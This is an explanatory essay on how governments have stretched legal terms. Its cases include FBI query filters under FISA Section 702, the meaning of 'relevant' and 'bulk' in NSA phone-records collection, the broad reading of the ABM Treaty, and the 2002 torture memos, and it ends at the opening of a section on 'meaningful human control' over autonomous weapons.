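The controls on searches work only if the FBI recognises when it is conducting a search. Congress defined a "query" as the use of one or more terms to retrieve raw Section 702 communications of or concerning U.S. persons. One FBI system had a filter that listed the people in contact with a target. A user could pick a name from a drop-down menu and read that person's messages.

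If the filter only sorted the results of an earlier search, picking a name was not a new query. The Justice Department investigated and told the court in February 2025 that it was a new query, because the system was using the chosen person's account as a search term. The FBI switched the filter off. By then the department could not access historical data that would show whether the past searches had been proper.

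The Brennan Center describes this as evasion, and notes that the FBI had not counted these searches or obtained the required approvals. The court did not accuse the FBI of bad faith in its account of the filter, and the designer of a drop-down menu may well not think of it as a search engine. But the effect on the engineer was the same as a redefinition, because an analyst could have picked her name from the list of people who wrote to the man in Lyon without triggering the protections Congress had required for typing it as a search term.

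An NSA system automatically searched Section 702 data for identifiers that the agency had tasked under Executive Order 12333, which defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. The government conceded the difference but argued that internal policies kept the NSA's use of the order within FISA's definition, so none of the searches broke the rules on this ground. The court did not think the information it had fully supported that conclusion, and asked for more.

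The dispute over filters returned in March 2026. On 17 March the court approved the programme's procedures for another year, but Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the judge raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The opinion is classified. The Brennan Center, relying on press reports, wrote that the FBI had been using a second, similar tool, seemingly with the Justice Department's approval this time, and that the NSA and CIA had their own tools.

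If those reports are right, the official figures for searches about Americans are too low. For 2025, ODNI reports 7,413 search terms for the FBI, up from 5,518. It reports 7,724 for the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center combined, slightly fewer than in 2024. The compliance rates would also be incomplete, because auditors cannot review searches that an agency never logged.

### The lapse in June 2026

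Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. House Republican leaders tried to renew it for five years, and then for the 18 months that President Trump had demanded. Both votes failed, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported, and Congress extended the law to 30 April instead. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill increased criminal penalties for abuse and added to the written statements that the FBI must provide for searches, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The Senate declined to take it up, and the two chambers agreed on another extension, to 12 June.

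Section 702 lapsed for the first time in its history after a failed House vote. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats had opposed an extension since Trump announced that Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, would oversee the intelligence agencies.

The collection continued under existing court orders, which allow it until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that supporters of the programme hoped to renew it before the new Congress arrived, and that Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted a vote by the end of the year, warning that the next Congress would pass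 "a very different 702". Ron Wyden, the senator who had questioned Clapper in 2013, opposed any renewal without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to achieving them.

The March 2026 opinion reportedly describes the uncounted searches. It also approved the procedures the programme still runs under. On 24 November the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued ODNI to obtain the opinion.

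## Why governments say "bulk" and critics say "mass"

The phone records programme that Clapper failed to mention to the Senate in 2013 rested on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the main counterterrorism law Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks, not on Section 702. Its key term was "relevant". The FBI could ask the surveillance court to make a company hand over "any tangible things", including business records, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that they were "relevant to an authorized investigation" into matters such as international terrorism. In May 2006 the court first accepted that a phone company's call records could meet this test as a whole.

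The order that Snowden leaked required Verizon to give the NSA, every day, the records of all calls within the United States or between the United States and another country. The records showed the phone numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said or the customers' names. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit noted that the government did not seriously dispute that every significant phone company had received a similar order.

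The court's rules limited what the NSA could do with the archive. According to the U.S. government's *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata Under Section 215* (2013), a white paper published two months after the leak, analysts could search only from a "seed", a number they reasonably suspected belonged to someone associated with a particular terrorist group. They could then follow the chain of contacts outward from the seed for up to three steps, or "hops". The NSA used fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. But if each number had been in touch with 100 others, and none of the contacts overlapped, three hops from a single seed would take in more than a million numbers.

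### How every call became "relevant"

The U.S. government argued that lawyers already gave "relevant" a broad meaning. In a civil lawsuit, a party can demand documents that might only lead to useful evidence. Courts have also let investigators take whole sets of records to find the few that mattered, including 15,000 patient files in one health care fraud case. Terrorists' calls were somewhere in the phone companies' records, and the government said analysts could find them only by assembling the whole set and tracing the connections. It conceded that no earlier case had involved collection on this scale, but said its reading would not cover every kind of record, because medical or library files do not connect to one another the way phone calls do.

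Judge Claire Eagan accepted the argument in August 2013, in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Amended Memorandum Opinion*. She compared Section 215 with the law that criminal investigators use to get the same records. That law requires "specific and articulable facts" and records that are "relevant and material". Congress had left both phrases out of Section 215, so Eagan concluded that the records needed only some bearing on the investigation. She reasoned that the whole set was relevant "out of necessity" because nobody could pick out the terrorists' calls in advance. In her view, the strict rules on searching and sharing the records made up for the low standard for obtaining them.

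Eagan also relied on Congress's renewal of Section 215 in 2011 without changing its wording. The executive branch had prepared a report on the programme for all members to read beforehand, and Eagan thought it unnecessary to ask how many had read it. She heard only from the government. The phone companies could have challenged the orders, but none had.

The Second Circuit rejected this reading in May 2015. It reasoned that the statute required records to be relevant to an "authorized investigation", and that the government had not identified one. The government was storing the records in case a future investigation needed them, which in effect treated all counterterrorism work as one enormous investigation. Section 215 also excluded "threat assessments", the preliminary inquiries that the FBI can open without specific facts to justify them. The court thought it odd that Congress would forbid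 the FBI to get records for an early inquiry but let the NSA get them before there was any inquiry.

The subpoena cases did not help the government much either. Those demands were limited by the facts of an investigation or by a period of time, whereas the phone orders covered every customer and calls not yet made. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit recalled that it had once narrowed a subpoena for the contents of an accountant's three filing cabinets. If "relevant" could cover everyone's phone calls, it could also cover bank records and emails. Congress could hardly have used the 2011 renewal to endorse an interpretation that the government had deliberately kept from the public and from much of Congress. The court did not decide whether the programme was constitutional.

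Some evidence suggests that Congress knew how loose the word "relevant" was. It had rejected proposals to limit Section 215 to records connected with suspected foreign agents, and Senator Russ Feingold had complained in 2006 that relevance was "an extremely low bar". But Senator Jon Kyl, defending the standard that year, described it as the ordinary test for subpoenas, and no subpoena had ever covered everyone's calls indefinitely. The Second Circuit's reading fits this history better. Congress made it easy to choose records for an investigation, but there is little sign that most members thought they were letting the government collect records without choosing among them.

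The government had more than its own lawyers' word to rely on, since by its count fourteen judges had approved the programme by August 2013. But they did so in secret, and the customers whose records were at stake could not argue against the government's reading until they learned of the programme through a leak.

### The 2015 repair

Congress replaced the programme with the USA FREEDOM Act, which President Obama signed on 2 June 2015. Landau and Lubin (2020), in *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value*, describe the Act's aim as letting intelligence agencies obtain call records only in strictly limited ways, and not in bulk. The Act's headings use the words "bulk collection" (U.S. Congress, 2015), but its ban on bulk orders for business records does not depend on what "bulk" means, because it forbids any order that does not use a "specific selection term".

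Such a term must specifically identify "a person, account, address, or personal device", or be some other specific identifier. It must also narrow the request as far as is reasonably practicable. Congress listed examples that would not normally qualify, including the name of a phone company, a city, a zip code or an area code. An order for all of Verizon's records, or for every call in Ohio, would therefore fail.

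To get call records on a continuing basis, the government had to use a term that identified an individual, an account or a personal device, and show reasonable suspicion of a link to international terrorism. The phone companies kept the full archive, but the government could then obtain the records of the target's contacts and of those people's contacts, which was two hops instead of the original three. *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, published by POGO, a group that campaigns against government abuses, calls this power a concession to win the intelligence agencies' support.

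Congress also tried to prevent another secret interpretation. Under the Act, the government must publish any significant surveillance court opinion on the meaning of "specific selection term", with redactions if necessary. But it can keep an opinion classified for national security reasons if it releases an unclassified summary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA FREEDOM Act Reinstates Expired USA PATRIOT Act Provisions* (2015). The public would have learned more about the secret interpretation of "relevant" from even a summary than it did between 2006 and 2013.

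The House committee's report on the bill promised an end to "indiscriminate, bulk collection". Marcy Wheeler's surveillance blog, emptywheel (2015), objected that the agencies used "bulk" to mean "everything", so the report promised only that they would not collect everything. The statute supports part of this complaint. In FISA a "person" can be a corporation, and the examples of forbidden terms mention communications and computing companies but not banks or money transfer firms. A judge might therefore approve a request for everything a small transfer firm held, if the judge agreed that the government could not practicably narrow it further.

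The new limits took effect only after 180 days. The ACLU, which had brought the case in the Second Circuit, says the surveillance court let the NSA restart the old programme for the transition. The NSA stopped collecting in bulk under Section 215 on 28 November 2015.

### Half a billion records from 40 targets

The Act also required the government to publish figures on how it used the new power. ODNI's *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding the Use of National Security Authorities* (2019) gives figures for the first three full years.

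| Year | Orders | Estimated targets | Call records the NSA received |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 40 | 42 | 151,230,968 |
| 2017 | 40 | 40 | 534,396,285 |
| 2018 | 14 | 11 | 434,238,543 |

That works out to about 3.6 million records per target in 2016 and more than 39 million in 2018. Just Security's *The Intel Community’s Annual Transparency Report Raises More Questions Than It Answers* took the increase from 2016 to 2017 as a sign that the reform might not be working as Congress intended.

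The totals do not show how many people the NSA collected records about. A single call can produce two records, one for each end, and the NSA counted the same record again each time it received it. ODNI gives the example of a target who calls two people, each of whom calls two more. If every connected pair makes 500 calls, the NSA receives 6,000 records about only seven phone numbers. Marketing calls also increase the totals, because a telemarketer that calls a target has many other contacts.

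The ban worked by the statute's own test, because an order now had to start from a particular person, account or device. It also ended the nationwide orders that the Second Circuit had objected to. But anyone who took "no bulk collection" as a promise that the NSA would hold few records about people it did not suspect would have been badly wrong. Congress limited how a request could begin and how many hops it could follow, but did not cap the number of records.

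In May 2018 the NSA began deleting all the call records it had obtained under the new power, because phone companies had sent it some records it had no authority to receive. It later shut the programme down, and the power expired in March 2020.

### What "bulk" leaves out

The ACLU called the original phone programme "mass call-tracking" and a "dragnet", and the government itself called it bulk collection. Both were describing the same facts, but their terms no longer cover the same thing when an agency filters what it gathers.

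President Obama defined "bulk" collection in January 2014 in Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), which set privacy rules for signals intelligence. The definition, which emptywheel quotes, covers "large quantities" of data that an agency, for technical or operational reasons, acquires "without the use of discriminants" such as specific identifiers or selection terms. President Biden kept almost the same wording in Executive Order 14086, which largely replaced the directive in October 2022.

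Suppose the NSA taps a cable that carries 100 million emails a day. Its software checks each one against a list of 50,000 addresses, stores the million that match and discards the rest. After a year the agency has 365 million emails, but none of this is bulk collection, because it used selectors. Suppose the agency also stores all 200,000 emails a day from a smaller link, intending to search them later. That probably is bulk collection, although this archive grows a fifth as fast.

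Under the 2016 manual, the 99 million discarded emails would not count as collected. Executive Order 14086 also allows for filtering, a stage that the National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) places between extracting signals from a source and storing the items of interest. The limits on bulk collection do not apply if an agency uses unfiltered data only briefly, in the first technical phase of targeted collection, and then deletes it.

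Critics rightly say that this is not what "bulk" means in ordinary English. A million emails a day is a bulk quantity. But the government's distinction does matter to the engineer in Ohio. If her message matches no selector, the first system discards it within moments, and no analyst can ever look for it. The second system keeps it, so someone may search for her years later for a reason nobody had in mind at the time.

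One weakness of the definition is that it does not say how narrow a discriminant must be. A foreign university's domain name might count as a selection term, and using it would collect the email of every student and professor there. The USA FREEDOM Act at least requires the term to narrow the request as far as practicable. Executive Order 14086 has no such rule in its definition of bulk, though the order does require all signals intelligence to be proportionate to an approved intelligence priority, taking into account the privacy of people of every nationality.

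A narrow definition of "bulk" keeps a lot of large-scale collection outside the order's rules on bulk collection. Under those rules, agencies must prefer targeted collection, and they may use what they collect in bulk only for a short list of purposes, such as countering terrorism, espionage and cyberattacks. The President can add to the list, and can keep the addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

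### Britain's bulk powers

British usage is wider. There, a bulk power is roughly one that gives the authorities access to large amounts of data, much of it about people who are not current targets. It does not matter whether the government or a company holds the data. By that standard, police use a bulk power even when they request a day's camera footage of a busy street, although the surveillance legislation does not cover such requests.

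Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the British agencies, examined bulk interception after the Snowden leaks and reported in March 2015. It found that GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, tapped only a small share of the channels that carry internet traffic. GCHQ then filtered and selected from that traffic, and its analysts read only a tiny fraction of what remained. The committee concluded that this was neither blanket nor indiscriminate surveillance. One of GCHQ's methods was to compare passing messages with a list of known addresses and discard those that didn't match. The British called this bulk interception, but it would probably count as targeted collection under the American definition, so an American official could truthfully deny that the same practice was bulk.

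Privacy groups such as Liberty and Big Brother Watch continued to call the system mass surveillance. Both sides could be right about the numbers, because the groups were counting the people whose messages GCHQ intercepted, while the committee was mostly counting the messages GCHQ's analysts read.

The dispute also revealed how broadly the government interpreted "external" communications. A law from 2000 let a minister authorise the interception of such communications, defined as those sent or received outside the British Islands, without naming a target. In 2014 Charles Farr, a senior Home Office official, told the tribunal that hears complaints against the agencies that a Google search or Facebook post by someone in Britain could be external because it went to a computer abroad. An email between two people in Britain remained internal, even if it crossed the Atlantic on its way.

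Parliament replaced the law with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which adopted "bulk" as the name for a group of powers. The Act sets out what each kind of bulk warrant allows but does not define "bulk" itself. Bulk interception must now aim mainly at messages that individuals outside the British Islands send or receive, so a search on a foreign computer no longer qualifies by itself. GCHQ may still intercept other traffic where it cannot avoid doing so. A judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve a minister's decision to issue a warrant.

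### Whether copying a message invades privacy

Much of the quarrel over "bulk" and "mass" is about when privacy is lost. Governments tend to say it is lost when someone examines the data. The U.S. government emphasised that most of the phone records were "never seen by any person", and argued in the Second Circuit that the ACLU could not sue without showing that someone had reviewed the ACLU's records. If a computer checks a message against a list and deletes it a second later, it is hard to identify anyone who has learned anything. Under a 1979 Supreme Court precedent, callers have no constitutional right to privacy in the numbers they dial. Judge Eagan of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court went further, reasoning that collecting from millions of people could not create a right that none of them had individually.

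The argument for acquisition is that taking the data gives the government an archive it can use to look into anyone's past, and the only protection left is a set of rules that a later government can relax. In 2014 President Obama cut the number of hops from three to two and required a judge to approve each seed, which improved the programme but also showed how much depended on the rules in force at the time. The records are also revealing. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit observed that one call to a hotline can suggest that the caller is a victim of domestic violence, has an addiction or is contemplating suicide. People who fear such an archive may stop making these calls, even if no analyst ever looks at the records.

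That court held that the ACLU could sue over the collection itself. It added that every search of the database covered the ACLU's records along with everyone else's, and that using a machine might reduce the intrusion but did not eliminate it. The government's emphasis on human readers also becomes less persuasive as software does more of the analysis. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei warning in 2026 that AI can assemble scattered data about anyone "automatically and at massive scale".

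The European Court of Human Rights took a middle position in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, which its Grand Chamber decided on 25 May 2021. The case concerned the British law from 2000. The court divided bulk interception into four stages: intercepting and first storing the messages, applying selectors, examining the results, and keeping or sharing them. It held that the right to private life applies at every stage and that the interference grows with each one. Intercepting a message and promptly discarding it does interfere with that right, but not particularly seriously.

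The court accepted that states may use bulk interception to protect national security, so the privacy groups lost their broadest argument. But because the right to privacy applied from the start, so did the need for safeguards, and the court found the old British system unlawful on three grounds. A minister had authorised the warrants instead of an independent body, the applications had not described the categories of selectors, and nobody had given prior internal approval to selectors linked to particular individuals. By then, the 2016 Act had brought in the judicial commissioners.

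In 2024 Parliament loosened part of that Act by creating a lighter regime for some bulk personal datasets, which are large files mostly about people of no intelligence interest. The regime covers datasets in which those people have "no, or only a low" reasonable expectation of privacy. A judicial commissioner approves categories of such datasets, but an agency can then decide that a particular dataset falls within an approved category. Which datasets get the lighter regime now depends heavily on what the agency considers a "low" expectation of privacy.

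The American definition came before a European court in 2025. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, had challenged the European Commission's decision to let companies send personal data to the United States. He argued in part that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or other independent body. The EU's General Court dismissed the case on 3 September. It held that EU law did not necessarily require prior approval, and that later review was enough if done by the Data Protection Review Court, which was set up inside the US Justice Department under Executive Order 14086. In *Big Brother Watch*, the lack of prior independent approval had been one of the three defects. Latombe appealed to the EU's highest court in October.

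## Missile defence and torture: two reinterpretations that were reversed

The government's reading of "relevant" lasted nine years before an appeals court rejected it. In two other disputes, the executive branch gave up, without a court order, a reading that had loosened a ban. The first concerned a treaty with the Soviet Union on missile defence, and the second the federal crime of torture.

### Lasers and the 1972 treaty

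In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. They reasoned that neither side would strike first if the other could still retaliate, and that neither would need extra missiles to overwhelm a shield. Each could keep a few interceptors at fixed sites on land. In Article V, reproduced in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, each promised "not to develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components that were mobile or based at sea, in the air or in space.

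In 1983 President Reagan announced the research effort that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars. It explored lasers and other weapons that might destroy missiles from orbit. Article V seemed to allow research on a space laser but not a test of one. On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty authorised the development and testing of systems that used new physical concepts, and ruled out only their deployment. The Federation of American Scientists calls this more permissive reading the "broad" interpretation and the traditional one "narrow".

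McFarlane had some support in the treaty's text. Agreed Statement D, a supplement to the treaty, deals with any future ABM systems "based on other physical principles". According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it obliged the parties to discuss specific limits on such systems. Article II lists the parts of an ABM system as interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* argued that the treaty's limits therefore covered only the technology of 1972. A laser is not an interceptor missile, and if Article V already banned lasers in space, the negotiators had little reason to write a separate statement about systems based on other physical principles.

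Both points can be answered under the narrow reading. Article II defines an ABM system by its purpose, countering strategic missiles in flight, and describes it as "currently consisting of" the three parts. "Currently" suggests that the list describes the systems of 1972 without limiting the definition to them. Agreed Statement D also has a purpose under the narrow reading. The treaty let each side develop and test fixed land-based systems, so either might have invented a ground-based laser, and the statement addressed what would happen next. A laser in space would still fall under Article V, like any other ABM weapon in space.

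The best argument for the broad reading came from the negotiating record. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan who had helped negotiate the treaty, wrote to McFarlane the day after the broadcast. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, Nitze recalled that the United States had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, but the Soviets had resisted and only reluctantly accepted a limit on deployment. If the Soviets had never agreed to a ban on testing such systems, it was hard to see why the United States should observe one alone. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser and a former federal judge, developed the case in a series of studies. He maintained that the text and negotiating history "fully justified" the broad reading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*.

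Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, thought Sofaer had confused two subjects that the negotiators had treated separately, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Interpreting the ABM Treaty*. If so, the Soviets' reluctance to limit unknown future systems on land did not show that they had refused to ban tests in space. Both governments had also followed the narrow reading since 1972, and the Soviets now insisted on it, even though Sofaer was in effect arguing that they had never given up the right to test in space.

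### Why the broad reading failed

Nitze considered the legal question ambiguous, but he advised against using the broad reading because the planned SDI programme, worth $26 billion over five years, already fitted within the traditional one. He was also thinking of a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which Washington called a Soviet violation. Agreed Statement F permitted large radars for tracking objects in space, and Moscow could defend its radar by reading that statement on its own. The American complaint depended on reading Statement F in light of the whole treaty, and Washington could hardly insist on that if it read Statement D in isolation.

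Many European members of NATO also opposed the change, and Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, complained that it would gut the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*. On 14 October, at most eight days after the broad reading became policy, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States would keep to the narrow one, although it considered the broad reading fully justified.

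The administration still claimed the right to switch to the new interpretation, and the Senate set out to remove that right. According to Frye (1986), *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact*, senators first spent months getting the negotiating record from an administration that wanted them to accept the new interpretation without examining the evidence. In March 1987 Nunn reported on what the Senate had heard before it approved the treaty. He found "beyond a reasonable doubt" that senators had understood it to ban the development of such weapons, and he accused Sofaer of omitting key testimony, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. Sofaer accepted that some Nixon administration officials had implied the narrow reading at the time, but did not think this decisive.

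Sofaer's position alarmed senators for reasons beyond missile defence. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) describes the "Sofaer Doctrine" as a claim that the executive could interpret a treaty using negotiating material it had never given the Senate. Under that doctrine, senators might approve a treaty based on officials' public explanation, and learn years later that the executive was using secret papers to interpret it differently.

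The Senate could resist the reinterpretation because Reagan needed its votes. Nunn threatened to delay the next arms treaty, a ban on intermediate-range missiles, and the Senate demanded that treaty's entire negotiating record. A defence bill contained language requiring congressional approval for any reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans*. When the Senate approved the missile ban in 1988, it added a condition that a President could not change a shared understanding of a treaty without the consent of the Senate or the approval of Congress. The Clinton administration's lawyers applied this condition in the 1990s, when they decided that redrawing a map under another arms treaty required such approval, even though they did not consider the change a formal amendment.

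In July 1993 the Clinton administration declared the narrow interpretation correct. *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation* (Malamud, 1993) reports that the administration told the Senate the ban applied "without regard to the technology utilized". The broad reading had lasted as a legal position for almost eight years, but the United States apparently never ran a test that depended on it, which made it easy to give up.

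Later administrations still wanted looser limits, but they pursued them openly. The Clinton administration sought an agreement with the other parties on which defences against shorter-range missiles the treaty allowed. President George W. Bush wanted a larger defence than any reading of the treaty would permit, so he gave the required six months' notice and left it in 2002.

### How "severe" came to mean organ failure

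In August of that year, Bush's Justice Department narrowed the meaning of torture. The 1984 UN Convention Against Torture defines torture as intentionally inflicting "severe pain or suffering", physical or mental, for purposes such as obtaining information. Governments must make torture a crime. They must also try to prevent lesser "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment", but need not make it a crime.

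The U.S. Department of Justice's *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004) traces how the United States qualified this definition when it ratified the convention. The Reagan administration had proposed a statement that torture required "excruciating and agonizing" pain, but critics thought the threshold too high and the Senate did not adopt it. The Senate instead adopted a version that required an act to be "specifically intended" to inflict severe pain or suffering and limited mental suffering to "prolonged mental harm" from listed causes, such as a threat of imminent death. Congress copied these terms into a criminal statute on torture abroad, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, or life imprisonment or the death penalty if the victim dies. The qualifications narrowed the American obligation, but other governments could read them and object.

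The 2002 reinterpretation was secret. The CIA was holding a suspected al-Qaeda figure, Abu Zubaydah, and wanted to know how harshly it could interrogate him. On 1 August Jay Bybee, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, signed a memo on the torture statute; his deputy John Yoo had drafted most of it. The memo, *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002), starts with the problem that the statute does not define "severe". Dictionary definitions suggested that severe pain was pain that was hard to endure, but an interrogator could not tell from that where to stop.

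Yoo and Bybee therefore looked for "severe pain" elsewhere in federal law and found it in health benefit statutes, which list it among the symptoms of a medical emergency that could seriously damage the body if untreated. They concluded that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". They also pointed out that the convention distinguishes torture from lesser cruelty, and that American courts had mostly found torture in cases involving severe beatings, electric shocks, mock executions and similar acts.

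The last two points support a high threshold, but the health statutes do not support this particular threshold. A patient with a kidney stone can be in severe pain while every organ keeps working. The statutes treat pain as a warning sign of possible damage and do not define how much pain counts as severe.

The ratification history was also awkward for Yoo and Bybee, because the Senate had not adopted the Reagan administration's phrase "excruciating and agonizing". They argued that the phrase meant much the same as "severe", citing 1990 testimony from Sofaer, then still the State Department's legal adviser, that it had not been meant to set a higher standard. But Sofaer had said this to reassure critics that the Reagan wording set no higher standard than the convention, while Yoo and Bybee used it to raise "severe" to the standard those critics had opposed. They justified giving such testimony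 special weight by citing a 1987 Justice Department opinion on how to use Senate ratification records, written during the ABM dispute.

Yoo and Bybee's reading of "specifically intended", an intent qualifier like some of the terms in OpenAI's Pentagon contract, was potentially even more permissive. They wrote that inflicting severe pain had to be the interrogator's "precise objective", and that in theory even knowing for certain that pain would follow was not enough. They relied on Supreme Court cases that distinguish aiming at a result from merely foreseeing it, and they warned that a jury would probably infer intent from such knowledge. The law here is unsettled. But an interrogator usually inflicts pain to get information, so a test that required pain to be the ultimate goal could excuse the conduct the convention describes.

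Several of the department's lawyers thought this was wrong. The Office of Professional Responsibility's *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009), an internal ethics report, quotes one who wondered whether the memo had left "just an anti-sadism statute". Yoo told the investigators that the key sentence was unclear. The memo also argued that the statute might be unconstitutional if applied to interrogations under the President's wartime powers, and that necessity or self-defence might excuse torture anyway.

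In a second memo of the same date, Bybee (2002) applied this reasoning to Abu Zubaydah, approving particular techniques on the grounds that the interrogators would lack the specific intent to cause severe pain or suffering. Under this advice and later approvals, the CIA waterboarded three detainees, pouring water over their faces to produce the sensation of drowning. The agency kept others awake for days, typically shackled standing up and naked except for a diaper.

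### A new definition and the same techniques

In June 2004 the *Washington Post* reported on the first memo and then published it. Jack Goldsmith, who now led the Office of Legal Counsel, had already withdrawn a similar memo for the military. When the White House asked him to reaffirm the leaked one, he decided he could not and withdrew it within days, less than two years after it had introduced the organ failure test. Goldsmith told the Office of Professional Responsibility that the withdrawal caused "enormous consternation" because officials thought the whole interrogation programme was in danger.

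On 6 August Goldsmith's successor, Daniel Levin, advised the CIA that it could lawfully waterboard a particular detainee under set conditions, though he called the question "close and difficult". On 30 December he published a replacement for the leaked memo. Levin rejected the organ failure test and held that severe physical suffering could count as torture even without severe pain. He declined to define specific intent, but wrote that a good motive was no defence. He thought the earlier reasoning implied that he could hit someone with a hammer to make them talk without violating the statute, which he found "ridiculous".

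A footnote limited the practical effect of these changes. Levin wrote that his office had reviewed its earlier opinions on detainees and did not believe that "any of their conclusions would be different" under the new standards. Those opinions were still secret, although the public could now read the better definition of torture.

Steven Bradbury, who took over from Levin, signed three more secret memos in May 2005. In the first, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2005), he accepted that Levin's published opinion controlled the analysis, then approved thirteen techniques, including waterboarding, forced nudity and extended sleep deprivation. Levin had written that severe physical suffering must last for some time, and Bradbury reasoned that the distress from waterboarding would be too brief to qualify because each application of water would last no more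 than 40 seconds. He relied on the CIA's assurance that medical staff would step in if a detainee was in danger of severe suffering, and concluded that nobody could reasonably think properly trained interrogators specifically intended to cause such suffering.

The second memo approved the techniques in combination. Deputy Attorney General James Comey tried to stop it, and later described heavy pressure from Vice President Cheney's office. Bradbury denied any pressure to reach a particular result, and argued that advice on each technique alone would have been incomplete, since the CIA used them together. That was a reasonable argument for analysing the techniques together, but Patrick Philbin, a department lawyer who had worked on the 2002 memos, did not think the analysis justified approving them. He doubted that keeping a shackled man awake for days while using other techniques on him would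 fall short of severe physical suffering.

The third memo dealt with cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The United States had ratified the convention on the understanding that this phrase covered only treatment that the Constitution already forbade. Bradbury concluded that the ban did not apply to the CIA's prisons abroad, and that the techniques would not violate it even if it did. He argued that the relevant constitutional test ruled out only conduct that "shocks the conscience", that this depended partly on the government's reasons for the conduct, and that preventing terrorist attacks was a very strong reason.

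In December 2005 Congress closed the geographical gap with the Detainee Treatment Act, which banned such treatment for detainees held anywhere in the world. But the Act defined the banned treatment in the same constitutional terms that Bradbury had interpreted in secret seven months earlier. In July 2007 he applied much of the same analysis to the new law and approved a reduced programme of six techniques, which still included extended sleep deprivation but not waterboarding. John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser, had objected that a draft was "a work of advocacy to achieve a desired outcome". Bradbury replied that Bellinger had supported the programme in his previous job at the White House.

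The leak discredited one definition, but the legal permission for harsh interrogation lasted almost six and a half years, from August 2002 to January 2009. In the ABM dispute, a foreign government and the Senate could see the new reading and retaliate. In the torture case, the detainees were in secret prisons, and Congress legislated without a public account of how government lawyers would apply its words.

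### Replacing an adjective with a list

On 22 January 2009, two days after taking office, President Obama barred officials from relying on any interpretation of interrogation law that the Justice Department had issued between 11 September 2001 and his inauguration. His order limited military and CIA interrogators to the techniques in the Army's published field manual when questioning detainees in armed conflict, and did not attempt a better definition of "severe".

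The lawyers largely escaped punishment. The department's ethics office found that Yoo and Bybee had committed professional misconduct, but Margolis, a senior official, overruled it the following January. In *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct*, Margolis (2010) reasoned that the office had not identified a clear existing standard that the two lawyers had violated. According to The Torture Database, he still found that they had shown "poor judgment" by overstating their certainty and underplaying opposing arguments.

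Because Obama's rule was an executive order, any later President could have revoked it. In November 2015 Congress put the main restriction into the annual defence law, as Senators John McCain and Dianne Feinstein had proposed. The law banned any interrogation technique that the field manual did not authorise and list, with exceptions for law enforcement agencies such as the FBI. Under the torture statute, a lawyer could approve waterboarding by arguing that the pain was not severe or that the interrogator did not specifically intend it. To approve waterboarding under the 2015 law, the lawyer would have to find it among the techniques that the manual authorises, and the manual expressly prohibits it. A closed list can also make this kind of reinterpretation harder in limits on AI use.

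The list still left room for argument. An appendix to the manual let interrogators isolate some detainees and allow them as little as four hours of continuous sleep a day, which human rights groups criticised as abusive. The law also referred to the manual instead of listing the techniques itself, so the Defense Department, which wrote the manual, might have added techniques later. Congress anticipated this by requiring the department to publish revisions 30 days before they took effect, and to review the manual every three years to ensure that its methods did not involve "the use or threat of force".

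A list also cannot settle whether a President may override it in wartime. Yoo and Bybee claimed such a power in 2002. Levin left the claim out of the 2004 opinion as unnecessary, without deciding whether it was wrong.

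## "Meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons

Campaigners for limits on autonomous weapons have built their main demand on the word "meaningful", which is about as open to interpretation as "severe". In April 2013 the British disarmament group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase began in the group's critique of British policy and soon spread to the United Nations. By March 2026 more than 70 states supported a binding standard that used it or a close variant, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre on the law of war.

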